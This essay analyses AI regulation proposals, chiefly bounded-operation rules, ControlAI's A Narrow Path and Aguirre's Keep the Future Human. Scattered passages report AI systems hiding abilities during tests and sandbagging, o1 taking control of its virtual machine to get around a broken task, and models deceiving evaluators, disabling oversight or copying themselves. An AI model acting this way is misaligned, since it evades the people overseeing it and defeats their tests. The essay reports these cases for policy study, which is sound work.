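# Tool-only AI proposals that use bounded-operation rules to stop AGI

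## How a rule about bounds can stop general AI

Between 2023 and 2026, several advocates of AI regulation proposed bounded-operation rules. Under such a rule, a government would permit an AI system only if its developer can specify limits on what the system does and what resources it uses, and can demonstrate that it will stay within them. The advocates expect narrow systems, such as software that looks for tumours in medical scans, to meet this requirement. They expect general-purpose systems that act on their own to fail it, and some favour the rule for that reason. If those systems do fail, the rule would in effect ban them without naming them.

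### Narrow AI, AGI and tools

Almost all current AI runs on neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the network scores well at some task. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) divides AI systems by breadth. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining for anything else. A standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones as it works.

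Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. He uses the term for AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best human experts. His definition is useful for discussing bounds because limiting an AI's actions takes away autonomy, and restricting it to a fixed list of tasks takes away generality. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far more capable than people, even people working together, at nearly every mental task.

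"Tool AI" is an older phrase whose meaning has shifted. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that, in his view, assumed AGI would be an agent with goals. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool displays the calculation while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky had raised the idea a year earlier in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay whose title is the main objection to the idea.

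Karnofsky's tool was a general AI. He wanted to remove its power to act without narrowing the range of subjects it could think about. Recent authors propose different limits. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that people can control, and he expects to achieve it by preventing any one system from being highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. *Keep the Future Human* lists the Go-playing program AlphaGo among the least troubling cases because it is capable but narrow. An all-purpose adviser that never acts would satisfy a limit on actions such as Karnofsky's, but its developer could not write a short list of its tasks.

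### What a developer would have to limit

The most direct bound is a fixed list of permitted tasks, but this doesn't settle much by itself, because the danger lies in what a system could do, even if nobody asks it to. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, therefore pairs each list of required abilities with a list of forbidden ones. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs must understand the scientific literature, translate it into a search through possible chemicals, and design tests on cells or lab-grown tissue. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, which would help it persuade people, or have the computer skills to copy itself out of the laboratory. Mateusz calls a system "unbounded AI" if nobody can justify an upper limit on its abilities that is low enough to rule out catastrophe.

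A limit on actions, by contrast, leaves the system's abilities intact and restricts which of them can affect the world. Security engineers give a program only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege, and they run risky programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing AI agents and lists sandboxing as a research priority. Such limits are properties of the whole system, which includes the model and the software around it. As Mateusz points out, the same model can gain abilities when a developer connects it to other programs and lose some when a monitor watches its reasoning. A demonstration that covers only the model may therefore not hold for the product. Aguirre addresses this worry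 in his definition of a "passive" system, which must remain nearly unable to act even after modest modification.

Resources are the easiest thing to count, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP measures the computation used to train a model (about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4, by the estimate Aguirre cites), and FLOP per second measures how fast it runs. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes chips that would enforce limits on computation. A regulator would license a set amount of computation or running time, and the model would stop when that allowance ran out unless the regulator renewed the licence.

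Limits on money and copying help stop an AI from getting around its other limits. An agent with a payment account might rent more computers. The host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast raises this case in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. A copy running on someone else's machine would be free of every restriction on the original.

### What would count as a demonstration

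The developer would normally present the evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines this as a report in which a developer sets out its reasoning and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. The format doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be, and the candidates differ greatly on this.

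Testing is the weakest and most common kind of evidence for a bound. Testers, including "red teams" who try to provoke bad behaviour, can show that a fault exists, but their failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. In their simplest example of a quantitative test, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails on average once per million miles would still have about a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and it would take about three million miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent. The estimate also holds only while the roads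 stay like the test roads. Dalrymple and colleagues expect stronger bounds from adversarial testing and varied simulations, though these too rest on assumptions about the conditions of use.

A further difficulty with general AI is that a model may detect that it is being tested and hide abilities it would use elsewhere. Casper and Mindermann report that such behaviour is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

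A stronger demonstration gives a probability of failure and reasons to believe it. Engineers often calculate this probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If each of two safeguards fails at most once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. This calculation depends on independence. Two filters trained on similar data may well miss the same attack, in which case the second adds little. The justification for such an assumption usually comes from theory. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

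Mathematical proof requires the most from a developer. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the developer needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check that the system meets the specification and issues a certificate anyone can audit. Specifying "causes no harm" is very hard. Specifying a bound such as "opens no network connection" is far easier, which is part of the appeal of bounds. But if the world model is wrong, a proof of either may not hold in practice.

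Which systems pass depends largely on how much evidence a regulator requires that a system will stay within its bounds. Many general systems might qualify if clean test results were enough, while a requirement for complete proof would also exclude a good deal of useful narrow AI. The rule would allow tools and stop AGI only if the standard were somewhere between the two.

### The argument in five steps

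The case that a bounded-operation rule would stop general AI runs as follows.

1. The law permits an AI system only if someone has demonstrated its bounds.
2. The developer carries the burden of proof, so an open question about the system counts against it.
3. People discover a trained neural network's abilities after training, and cannot read them from its code.
4. A general system can attempt tasks that nobody listed in advance.
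5. So narrow systems tend to pass and general ones tend to fail, although the rule never mentions AGI.

Steps 1 and 2 are policy choices, which their defenders present as ordinary practice in dangerous industries. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that bridge builders calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it, and that nuclear engineers work out in advance how a plant might fail. He says AI developers often do not know what a model can do until training ends, and may still be finding new abilities a year later. Dalrymple and colleagues would also put the burden on developers, but only above some threshold of risk or capability.

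Step 3 is a claim about how people make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but an optimisation procedure finds the weights of a neural network, so ControlAI calls the result a "found system". Developers do have scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking more computation to better performance. Miotti objects that developers can use these laws to predict that a model will be stronger, but not the size at which it will learn to write code or persuade people.

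For step 4, Aguirre separates three things that might be unpredictable: a system's scope (the fields it works in), its behaviour (the kinds of things it does) and its results (its particular outputs). A strong chess program will make moves that no human foresees, but it will keep playing chess, so only its results are unpredictable, and a bound does not need to cover those. All three are uncertain for a general-purpose model. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired many abilities they had neither intended nor predicted.

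The argument depends more on step 4 than on step 3, because AlphaFold is also a found system, and nobody can read its abilities from its weights either. Miotti's own example of a system that can be bounded is a network that scans for cancer. It has seen only medical images, can output only text, and cannot run code, so its developer can be confident that it will not break into other computers. He makes the same case for AlphaFold and concedes that the confidence falls short of certainty. In both cases, people feel able to bound the system because its training data, outputs and connections are narrow, and all three are very wide for a general-purpose agent with internet access.

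### How this differs from a prohibition or a compute cap

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains both an outright prohibition on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and a bounded-operation rule, which forbids "unbounded" AI, meaning any system that lacks a safety case. To enforce the prohibition, a regulator must decide what counts as surpassing human intelligence and show that a given system does it. Enforcing the bounded-operation rule requires only a finding that the developer's safety case is missing or inadequate. A prohibition also lasts until lawmakers repeal it, while a bounded-operation rule allows a general system as soon as its developer produces an adequate safety case.

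A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train or run AI. Aguirre proposes starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. Caps are comparatively easy to verify, but he says computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose agent with 10²⁶ FLOP and another trains a protein model with 10²⁸. The cap would allow the agent and block the protein model, while a bounded-operation rule would probably do the reverse. Aguirre wants caps as a backstop. He also proposes a safe harbour, under which developers who show that a system is narrow, weak or passive avoid the stricter liability that would otherwise apply.

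Steps 3 and 4 are disputed, at least as reasons to expect general systems to fail the rule permanently. Miotti thinks a general system could in principle be bounded, though nobody has done it yet. Aguirre thinks systems built by current methods are unpredictable even in principle, but that other methods might produce systems with guaranteed limits. Step 5 assumes that a permitted tool remains a tool after users connect it to other software or let it act for them. Critics have doubted this since Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. People who want general AI built reject the first two steps.

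## ControlAI's plan to forbid AI whose capabilities cannot be bounded

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, its plan for avoiding human extinction by superintelligence, in October 2024. The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", is a set of laws and national institutions that ControlAI wants countries to adopt immediately. It expects these to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international bodies so that rivalry between states doesn't undo those laws. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to build very powerful AI that people can control. The bounded-operation rule is part of Phase 0, along with a prohibition on superintelligence, bans on AI that improves AI and on AI that can escape its environment, and a licensing system.

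### Why the plan asks for 20 years

Miotti defended the plan in an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast released on 25 October 2024. He believes that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with present knowledge. He attributes the danger to scientists' inability to measure intelligence the way physicists measure temperature, which means nobody can say in advance how capable a new model will be. If scientists knew how much intelligence would let a system overpower people, a regulator could set a limit below that point and add a safety margin, as engineers do for a bridge. Until they know, he argues, building superintelligence is too dangerous.

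Miotti doesn't expect the companies' methods to solve this problem. The dominant method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes well-rated answers more likely. Miotti compares this to training an animal you don't understand with candy and a stick. The method shapes what the model does in training but reveals little about how it works inside or what it will do in new situations. Even if one company solved the problem, its rivals could still release a dangerous system, so he wants laws and a treaty as well as research.

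ControlAI estimated that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away. The lower figure draws on a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the upper one allows for the chance that adding computation stops helping and progress has to come from better algorithms. Miotti gives two reasons for choosing a 20-year pause. With a definite number, planners must ask whether the measures together would hold for that long, not just whether each would help a little. He also guesses that governments need about that long to set up regulators, agree on a treaty and build the basic science, given that such projects usually run late. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, suggested that in principle the pause should last until the problems are solved, with 20 years as a figure for people to rally around, and Miotti agreed.

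Docker also raised the objection that a worldwide ban would require intolerable control over what people may develop. Miotti answered that people are already forbidden to build nuclear weapons in their backyards, and are glad of it. He added that if dangerous AI spreads first, governments will need far more surveillance to keep the world stable. A limit adopted early, he argued, would mostly concern large data centres, which are few and easy to find.

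Some readers thought the plan's introduction was more confident than its evidence justified. When ControlAI announced the plan on an online forum, one reader found no source in the footnotes for the claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Another objected to the claim that companies treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if", because the people cited had written only about what they expected or thought possible. These objections bear on the plan's case for urgency, not on its proposals.

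### AI that improves AI

ControlAI treats the ban on AI improving AI as a condition for all the other measures, because a limit on an AI system does little if someone can use that system to build a stronger one without the limit. The ban applies only to "found systems", such as trained neural networks, and exempts software that people write to avoid outlawing ordinary programming.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said the plan would forbid OpenAI to develop GPT-5 with considerable help from GPT-4. It would allow a company to use AI to transcribe its development meetings, and Nvidia to use AI to design chips, although better chips also speed up AI development. People could still improve AI themselves. Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code from a language model to improve the company's systems. Miotti gave no definite answer, but said that such uses lie on a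 spectrum, that they become more dangerous as people delegate more to the machine, and that courts would settle the edge cases.

In the forum discussion, one reader thought the ban was not worth including because it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems made the ban much less burdensome, since it covered only a very small part of AI activity and excluded most innocuous software. A commenter then asked whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, because developers find their weights by optimisation. If so, the commenter wrote, the rule was still fairly onerous.

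The commenter is right about the definition. Most of the world's software is handwritten and falls outside it, but almost all current AI falls within it. However, the plan forbids using found systems to improve other found systems, not found systems as such. Somebody can ask ChatGPT to draft a letter without breaking this rule, but an OpenAI engineer who asks it to repair training code may well break it. The rule therefore mainly restricts companies that build AI, and it restricts them heavily. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding up their engineers' work with their own models, and the practice has grown since.

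The ban could also cover some safety work. ControlAI's regulator brief words the ban more broadly, saying that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, "particularly" those that people did not write directly. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests. This method usually relies on a second neural network, which learns to predict human ratings and then scores the main model's answers during training. Read literally, the brief would forbid this. The term "found system" describes how a program was made, not what it can do, so it can't be used to sort such cases or to separate tools from general AI. The plan relies on other rules for the latter.

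### AI that can escape its environment

An AI system's environment is the set of computers, accounts and networks that its developer has assigned to it, and a system that breaks out is no longer bound by the restrictions there. Miotti's example of breaking out, given on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, reported in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer security puzzle that was broken, so the model couldn't solve it in the intended way. By his account, o1 gained full control of the virtual machine it was running on, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server. Miotti acknowledges that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out, and he wants outside inspectors, not the companies, to decide such questions.

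Under the plan, a company would have to show that it isn't intentionally developing such models. If it discovered the ability in a model, it would have to remove or contain it. If it could do neither, Miotti says the model shouldn't exist. Docker asked whether companies would prevent escapes anyway, since a hedge fund gains nothing from a trading program that escapes its limits and breaks the law. Miotti replied that competition pushes companies to give systems more access because that makes them more useful in the short run.

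ControlAI has worded this rule in two ways. Its regulator brief says that AI systems must not be *able* to escape. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, says that they must not escape and notes that models should not become capable of evading security measures. The stricter first wording requires a company to prove that its model lacks the skill, while under the looser second wording it might be enough to prove that the sandbox holds. Both versions also let the regulator forbid developer-authorised access to outside networks if it judges the extent of the access unsafe. A regulator could stop many general-purpose agents with that power alone, since much of their value comes from working on the internet.

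### What a developer must show about bounds

The bounds rule is the closest the plan comes to a general test for AI. *A Narrow Path* would let a developer deploy a system only with a valid safety case. The case must cover "capabilities of concern", which Miotti describes as anything dangerous, or illegal in the relevant country, such as help with biological weapons or with classified information about nuclear weapons. For each of these, the developer must be able to state what the system will and won't be able to do under given conditions.

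The plan lets developers choose the method. Miotti suggests they could use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, if researchers can develop it far enough to show that a general model will not produce certain information. Developers could also control what the model learns. If a company could guarantee that a model's training data contained no chemistry, and that the model had not worked any out from the rest of its data, Miotti would accept this as proof that the model cannot discuss chemistry.

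The chemistry example shows that the rule doesn't require a system to be narrow. The model could write essays, translate, give legal advice and play games, as long as it knew no chemistry. But the developer would have to do the same for every other capability of concern, and some are hard to remove. Most people would call an assistant that only writes computer programs narrow, but it can probably also write code that trains neural networks or looks for holes in a sandbox, because both are programming. Removing those abilities without ruining the product would be difficult, so the developer would more likely argue that the assistant won't use them.

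In its regulator brief, ControlAI describes a safety case as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". A company could try to meet this standard by training a model to refuse and adding filters, even if the model could otherwise explain how to make a pathogen. Miotti's comparison with bridges suggests a stricter standard, under which the developer must be able to calculate a limit on the AI in advance. Today's chatbots might meet the first standard if the regulator were lenient, but they would have little chance of meeting the second. The brief sets no maximum probability of failure for an argument to count as "robust".

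The deadline for the safety case matters just as much. On the podcast, Miotti asks for the prediction before deployment, and *A Narrow Path* requires the safety case at the same point. ControlAI's regulator brief and its submission to the US government say that a system without a safety case should not be "developed or deployed". If the case is due only before deployment, a company may train a large general model, study it for months and then argue about what it found. During that time, staff may be using the model and it could be stolen. A deadline before development would require the company to put limits on a model that doesn't exist yet. By Miotti's account, nobody can yet do that for a large language model, though the maker of a tumour scanner can. Applied strictly, the earlier deadline would therefore stop new general models almost at once and leave many narrow ones alone.

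The developer would submit its case to a national regulator. ControlAI proposes to turn the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had opened to study the technology into these regulators. An AI Safety Board inside the regulator would set the thresholds and decide which capabilities count, with help from a scientific advisory group. The board would have wide discretion, since its list of capabilities and its standard of evidence would determine how much of the current industry could continue.

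The four prohibitions (on superintelligence, unbounded AI, escape and AI improving AI) also apply to models too small to need a licence. In principle, then, even the maker of a spam filter needs a safety case. Miotti would presumably answer that such a case is easy to write, but a small firm would still have to write it and the regulator would have to read it.

### Licences and the remote-worker test

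ControlAI also proposes a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence and have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

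A data centre running constantly just below the compute threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti calls this delay a breakout time, by analogy with the time a country would need to build a nuclear bomb after breaking its commitments, and he wants it to last years so that inspectors have time to notice. Ten such data centres working together could in theory cut the delay to about four months. Docker raised this problem, and Miotti replied that slow links between distant sites make such training inefficient, and that an international system could sanction countries that tried it.

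A further licence covers applications that developers build on a licensed model. ControlAI's US submission would require developers to declare the purposes and economic sectors for which they will use the model. Approval would be automatic where an application closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant capability. According to a note, the rule should stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for one narrow use. It is a modest version of the fixed task list and depends on users staying within the declared purpose.

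As one forum commenter objected, computation is a poor guide to ability when algorithms improve. The plan addresses this by testing AI systems against remote workers, people who do their jobs entirely through a computer. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said that a system that outperforms these workers should count as crossing the computation threshold, however little computation went into it. He prefers this test to the usual benchmarks, which companies train their models to beat and which mainly compare one AI with another.

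These licences matter most for AI at roughly human level. In its US submission, ControlAI defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do, and warns that building it would endanger everyone. Yet the submission prohibits only AI that *surpasses* human intelligence in general tasks. A system that only equalled people would be AGI but would not be prohibited, so to stop it a regulator would have to refuse a licence or find that it lacked an adequate safety case. The bounds rule is therefore the plan's means of restricting systems between current models and superintelligence, which it does not explicitly ban.

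### The regulator's powers

*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop a training run or an entire project, permanently revoke a company's licence, have the responsible team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve the company and auction its assets. ControlAI's regulator brief adds the power to delete AI systems that break a prohibition.

Such powers require a regulator that politicians and companies can't easily pressure. For the United States, ControlAI recommends an agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by a panel of commissioners who serve staggered terms and are split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from the regulated companies could fund it, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration. The model would be harder to copy in countries without a tradition of independent agencies, a problem that one study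 of the plan examined for China.

The plan relies on the AI developer or the company that supplies its computers to shut a model down in an emergency. A forum commenter pointed out that both might hesitate because a shutdown would be costly for them. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the power to shut models down instead, and letting companies sue if it acted needlessly. The commenter later concluded that the plan's proposals for controls built into chips would give the regulator this power, with voluntary shutdown as a stopgap until such chips are common.

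### What narrow AI could still do

ControlAI maintains that people would lose little of what they want from AI under these restrictions. In its US submission, it argues that "tool" or "narrow" AI can serve cancer research, economic growth and national security without the capabilities that make a system dangerous to develop. Miotti expects enormous change even during the pause. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he predicted that, at current rates, AI would automate the vast majority of labour without any superintelligence, and that work and education would look completely different within five to ten years.

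Narrow systems alone seem unlikely to do that. Employers would need either thousands of separate tools or general models good enough to replace remote workers, and the plan treats that level of performance as a warning sign. Miotti's prediction seems to depend on regulators licensing many fairly general systems.

He also concedes that a controllable tool can be deadly. He imagines a more powerful AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology. It would not act on its own, but someone could use it to create a pathogen that killed millions. For research of this kind, Phase 1 includes an international laboratory called GUARD, which would work under national-security protection and share its results with member countries once it had proved them safe. GUARD might release some results only to governments.

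This example suggests that a bounds rule doesn't always favour tools. Miotti lists help with biological weapons as a capability of concern, so the chemistry tool might well fail, while the general model without any chemistry would pass on that point. Whether a system passes depends on which particular harms its developers can rule out. Broad systems have more harms to rule out, so they are likely, but not certain, to fail.

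### An outside review, and a bill

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one to find faults in *A Narrow Path*. Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six of the plan's policies. According to the abstract on Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* page, Giftson found that the policies on AI capabilities had vague definitions and lacked technical soundness. Giftson also found that states had too little incentive to join the treaty, that the licensing system was inequitable, and that the plan did not provide for rare and extreme events.

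Giftson produced this analysis in a competition that lasted a day or two, so it carries less weight than a full study. But its charge of vagueness is fair, because ControlAI's documents switch between what an AI can do and what it will do, and between a safety case before training and one before release. An unnamed reviewer for the competition called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its point about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging would undermine both the remote-worker test and any safety case that rests on test results, because a low score would no longer show low ability.

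Giftson proposes stricter measures than the original plan, with oversight beginning at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it are adequate. Giftson acknowledges in the abstract that even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The moratorium would openly halt general AI, which the bounds rule might do indirectly. It would also spare regulators from judging safety cases for general models before anyone knows how to write a good one.

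ControlAI has since concentrated on national legislation. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks countries to adopt the measures at home first and then build pressure for a treaty. For Britain, the group drafted a bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would ban the development of superintelligence in the country, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start moving Britain towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, has introduced it as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

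## Anthony Aguirre's plan to close the gate on autonomous general AI

Aguirre wants much the same outcome as ControlAI, but his plan contains fewer outright prohibitions. In *Keep the Future Human*, he places AGI and superintelligence behind "Gates" that he says governments should close before any company goes through. He writes that he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, though he expects its more centralised approach to need even more political will than his own.

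Aguirre separates AI that governments must prevent, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from AI that they can manage. A ban needs a precise definition and a practical way to check compliance, and it has to be international because a company can escape a national ban by moving abroad. Powerful general AI short of a runaway to superintelligence already exists and comes in many degrees, so he would leave it to regulators and courts.

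### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People already live with AI that has one or two of these properties. A chess program plays better than any human but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only to drive. The chatbots of early 2025 could discuss nearly anything but mostly left the user to act. Each limitation gives people a way to keep control. So far only humans have combined all three properties, which lets a person run a company or do original research. An AI with all three could replace that person altogether, and its owner could copy it and run it faster.

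Aguirre expects people to lose control of autonomous general AI. A capable agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, much as companies that pursue profit also pursue political influence. He points to tests in which existing models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere. Developers can train a model to behave well, but he says they have no method, even in theory, for making it reliably care about what people value.

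Aguirre argues that people would lose control of events even if AGI were perfectly obedient to its owner. If a company built such a system, rival governments, some of them with nuclear weapons, would fear that whoever controlled it could soon overpower them, and they would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. A chief executive whose competitors relied on AGI for their decisions would have to do the same or fall behind. Because the advice would be good, people would follow it more and more, until they were only clicking "yes, go ahead".

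The argument about war depends on rivals expecting AGI to bring a decisive advantage. If they expected it to spread widely and bring benefits slowly, they would have less reason to attack. The argument about delegation also applies to an all-purpose adviser that never acts. Aguirre would regulate that adviser more lightly than an agent, although executives could come to depend on it just as heavily.

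Aguirre thinks a halt is practical because the only known way to build powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. This takes specialised chips that very few companies can make, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy software. He wants the halt to come before development because once a company has spent a fortune on a dangerous system, it will be under pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the system.

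### What counts as autonomous, general and intelligent

Appendix D of *Keep the Future Human* contains the definitions a regulator would apply. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. The definition includes systems that could easily be modified to do this, so adding an approval button alone doesn't exempt a system. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, while GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.

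A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, succeeds at tasks its developer did not specifically train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies, and so does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and many video games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.

A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

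None of these definitions contains a number. An inspector would have to decide how many steps are "many" and how much oversight is "significant", and a developer with a valuable product would argue over both. Aguirre accepts such grey areas for AI that governments manage, but he wants a quantity inspectors can count for AI that governments must prevent.

### Counting the computation behind a model

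Under the first of Aguirre's four measures, a standards body would write rules for counting computation, and developers would report every model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. By Aguirre's rough estimate, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run a model at that speed, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which together cost about $5 million when he wrote. At that rate, a cluster would reach the training threshold in about four months. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later would have to attach a cryptographically certified total to each output.

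Keep the Future Human counts toward its cap every computation that could have changed the final output. This includes data preparation and any earlier model whose output went into the training data, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Trial models that a human rejected do not count. The rule stops companies from avoiding the cap through distillation, in which a company trains a huge model, has it write millions of worked answers, and trains a small model on them. The small model's own training might take only 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the large one took 2 × 10²⁷, that computation counts toward the small model's total and puts it over the cap too.

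Under this rule, totals can grow from one generation to the next even if training runs stay the same size. Suppose a company trains one model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses text from that model to help train another of the same size. The second model's total is at least 10²⁷ FLOP, although each training run used only half that amount.

### Caps on training and speed

Aguirre's second measure caps training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap was higher than the training compute of any model that existed in March 2025. The speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or half a billion dollars' worth of B200s at the price above.

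The speed cap's effect on a system depends on how the system works. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the cap would allow about 30,000 copies to run together at that speed. But o3 reasons at length before it answers. On each question in ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, it probably used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, while a competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is right at the cap. It could still have answered the same questions within the cap by running more slowly.

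The accounting rule counts only computation that could have changed a given output. The speed cap should therefore apply separately to each conversation a chatbot has with a million users, but to the combined computation of a thousand agents that exchange messages while working on one project.

Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Besides Aguirre's metered licences, a chip could be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also shut itself off in the wrong location. Several authorities could each hold a key, so that the chip would run only if enough of them agreed. Phone makers already use similar security to make stolen phones useless to thieves.

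*Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how governments might introduce these measures. The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. Within about a year, a US agency registers every run above 10²⁵ FLOP and chipmakers begin to add the controls. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips then set up an international agency, and its members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out. The agency could later lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers offered strong enough guarantees.

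Aguirre admits that governments would gain a great deal of control over how people use computing power, and he expects complaints about privacy and surveillance. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improve.

### Strict liability and how to avoid it

Aguirre's third measure would impose strict liability on companies that build or host AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, but not on the people who use it. In an ordinary US accident lawsuit, the victim has to show that the defendant was at fault. Under strict liability, which courts apply to explosives and wild animals, the defendant has to pay for the harm even without fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be liable, and the companies would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be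 personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also halt a training run that endangered the public.

Aguirre has practical reasons for favoring a liability rule. Several companies may contribute to one AI product that nobody fully understands, so a victim could rarely prove who was at fault for a failure. Lawsuits take years, and the eventual fines mean little to very large companies. Legislators could also pass the rule without first writing detailed technical standards. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force.

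A developer can return to ordinary liability through any of five safe harbours. Small systems qualify if their computation, in training and operation, is below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps. Weak systems qualify if they are roughly below expert level at their intended tasks. Narrow systems and passive systems also qualify, as do systems whose developer can guarantee that they are safe, secure and controllable. An agency or accredited auditor must approve a safety case for any system claiming a safe harbour, except small systems, which need only credible figures for their computation.

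The exception for small systems leaves a gap. Legislators could set the threshold as high as 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the estimate for GPT-4. A company that trained an autonomous general agent just below that threshold would avoid strict liability without limiting what the agent could do. A lower threshold would narrow the gap but require safety cases for a larger number of harmless systems.

A more basic weakness of liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Aguirre agrees that lawsuits are the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. While governments set up a licensing system, he wants liability to influence companies, and he hopes it will keep them from building full AGI until they can control it.

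### Bounds on tasks and on actions

The safe harbour for narrow systems comes closest to a bounded-operation rule. To qualify, a system must have a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations", and its developer must have designed and trained it specifically for them. The training requirement matters because a general chatbot instructed to discuss only tax law retains its chemistry and programming abilities, which a determined user may be able to access.

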